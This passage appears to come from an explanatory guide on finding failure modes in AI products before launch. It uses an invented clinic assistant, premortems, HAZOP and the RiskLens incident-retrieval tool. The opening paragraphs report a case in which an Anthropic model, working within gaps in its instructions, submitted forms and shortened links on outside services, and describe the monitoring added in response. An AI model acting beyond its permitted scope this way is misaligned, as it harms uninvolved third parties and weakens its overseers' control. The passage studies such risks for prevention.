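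The model's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Like the pruned fault tree, the list looked reasonably complete, and the gap is obvious once someone points it out. A reviewer who read the instructions as the owner of a random website would probably have asked what the model might send. An STPA analyst who asked when submitting a form would be unsafe might have asked the same thing. This is easy to say in hindsight, and asking would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

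Park reports that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic doesn't rely on instructions alone, since real users give vague tasks every day. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them. That test is sensible, but like planting known faults, it can't show how the tools would handle an action that nobody has listed.

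Outsiders can shorten the delay. Anthropic's staff noticed the link-shortening themselves, but Park adds that the operator of one of the services, who had never chosen to use Claude, also reported it to the company. A clinic can get the same kind of monitoring for very little money by giving its pharmacist a phone number for reporting odd approvals.

### What records of other people's failures add

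A team can get facts it lacks from failures that have happened elsewhere. If another clinic's reminder has reached the wrong member of a family, the developers could learn about shared phones from its incident report, without anyone having to imagine them. The few relevant reports are hard to find among thousands.

Tang and colleagues built RiskLens to find past AI incidents that resemble what could go wrong with a new product. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies, and on descriptions of 10,443 AI products. GPT-4o labels each product and incident on eight features, including the technology, the field of use, the scale and the intended users. A ranking model then scores each incident against the product by adding a weight for every feature that matches and a weight for how similar their descriptions are. Technology counted most, followed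 by field of use. The tool shows the top five incidents, with a generated scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product.

The features let RiskLens match a product to incidents that involve the same danger, even when the descriptions have few words in common. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it suggested a case in which users of the chatbot company Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A simpler system that compared only the text suggested a dispute about the images used to train a picture generator.

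In blind comparisons of the two systems' suggestions for 50 products not used in training, GPT-4o chose those from RiskLens in 212 of 246 pairs (86 per cent). It also chose them for 128 of 150 later products (85 per cent). But GPT-4o had also produced the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so the judge and the ranking model probably favour some of the same kinds of suggestion. One of the researchers checked 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them, which is reassuring, though an outside expert would have been better.

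The researchers also watched 21 people with some experience of AI, mostly students and researchers, use the tool. Each drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, explored the incidents and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence, and one participant said, "It made my decision feel more defensible." There was no control group, so the higher ratings may have come partly from having another hour or so to think. Nobody else rated the plans, so participants may have felt more confident in plans that were no better.

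The participants' complaints were more informative. Participants wanted the tool to consider vulnerable groups, national laws and the safeguards a product already has. The researchers turned these complaints into 13 more features, and GPT-4o then chose RiskLens in 91 per cent of pairs, up from 86 per cent. They had also rewritten the judging criteria to reflect the same complaints, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the new features alone.

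None of this shows that the suggested incidents later happened to the products, or that a team would have missed them. To find out, someone could take products launched two years ago, ask the tool for its top five incidents and compare them with what went wrong. Until then, the clinic should treat each suggestion as a question about its own system. It should also write its own list before asking the tool, as the participants did.

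### A full run at the clinic

In this invented example, the clinic has a month before its assistant goes live. It decides in advance to count a failure mode as serious if it could injure a patient or reveal private information, and to stop searching once two different exercises in a row turn up no new serious failure modes. Before anyone else starts, the developers hand over a dated list of the failures they already test for, so that the clinic can later tell which findings are new.

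| Exercise | Staff hours | Failure modes | Already listed | New | New and serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own list | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Premortem | 7 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Viewpoint review, role-play, attacker persona | 19 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Talks with four patients and the pharmacist | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| HAZOP on the path of a message | 12 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Past incidents | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
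| Persona tests | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **52** | | | **34** | **12** |

In the premortem, the team finds the chest-pain message and the weekend queue. By imagining other viewpoints, they add the duplicate approval, the pharmacist who can't reach anyone about a wrong dose, and the former partner. They learn about shared phones only when a patient mentions that her father reads everything that arrives on hers. Another user, who writes on his mother's behalf, says he took the assistant's "thank you" to mean that a nurse had read his message.

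In the HAZOP, the guide word "less" leads someone to ask what happens if only part of a message arrives. A developer finds that the assistant cuts off long messages and so misses the last line, where a patient who dislikes making a fuss might mention her chest symptoms. The review of past incidents turns up a chatbot that promised a service the company didn't offer. In the persona tests, the night cleaner writes at four in the morning to ask for an appointment "tomorrow", and the assistant books the wrong day. The clinic stops looking for more failures because neither of these last two is serious.

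Some failures may remain when the clinic stops searching. A capture-recapture estimate would probably indicate more, and all the exercises relied on the same few people. Meeting the stopping rule only means that another hour of searching is likely to be worth less than an hour of checking.

The clinic now has 34 failure modes to check. The nurse and a developer drop seven that can't happen, such as the assistant prescribing a drug by itself, but keep them on file in case they are wrong. The developers test 21 of the other 27, trying each one 60 times. Nine never occur in these tests. A failure that happens 5 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of not appearing in 60 tries (0.95⁶⁰), so one developer has to rerun those nine tests whenever the supplier changes the model. The other 12 occur, and the clinic fixes ten of them completely and two partly.

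That leaves eight failures that could still happen after launch: the two that are only partly fixed, four that depend on how people behave and two that depend on later events. Each gets one owner, who must have the power to act on it.

| Surviving failure | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses a symptom that a patient only hints at | Doctor | Reads 50 routine refills a week; one urgent miss stops automatic filing |
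| A reminder reaches someone else on a shared phone | Receptionist | Asks each patient how to send reminders, and logs complaints |
| A patient thinks a nurse has already read the message | First developer | Asks five patients a week what they took the reply to mean |
| The nurse approves requests without reading them when the queue is long | Project manager | Adds a second person if the queue passes 30 |
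| Patients book appointments only to chase a refill | Receptionist | Counts bookings by patients with an open request |
| The pharmacist can't reach anyone about a doubtful approval | Nurse | Calls the pharmacy's contact number every Saturday |
| The supplier changes the model and an old test fails | Second developer | Forecast: 60 per cent within six months |
| Patients go on phoning, so the lines stay busy | Project manager | Forecast: 40 per cent that calls in month three are at least 90 per cent of the old level |

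The manager owns the fourth failure because he set the target that made the nurse hurry. If the nurse owned it, the clinic would be asking her to report that she had stopped reading.

After six months, the clinic compares its incident log with the original list of 34 failures. Suppose the log contains 15 different failures and 11 of them were on the list, a recall of 73 per cent. For each of the other four, the team asks who could have known about it. If the receptionist knew about three of them, the team should give her more time to write in the next premortem. If nobody at the clinic knew, the team should talk to more than four patients next time.
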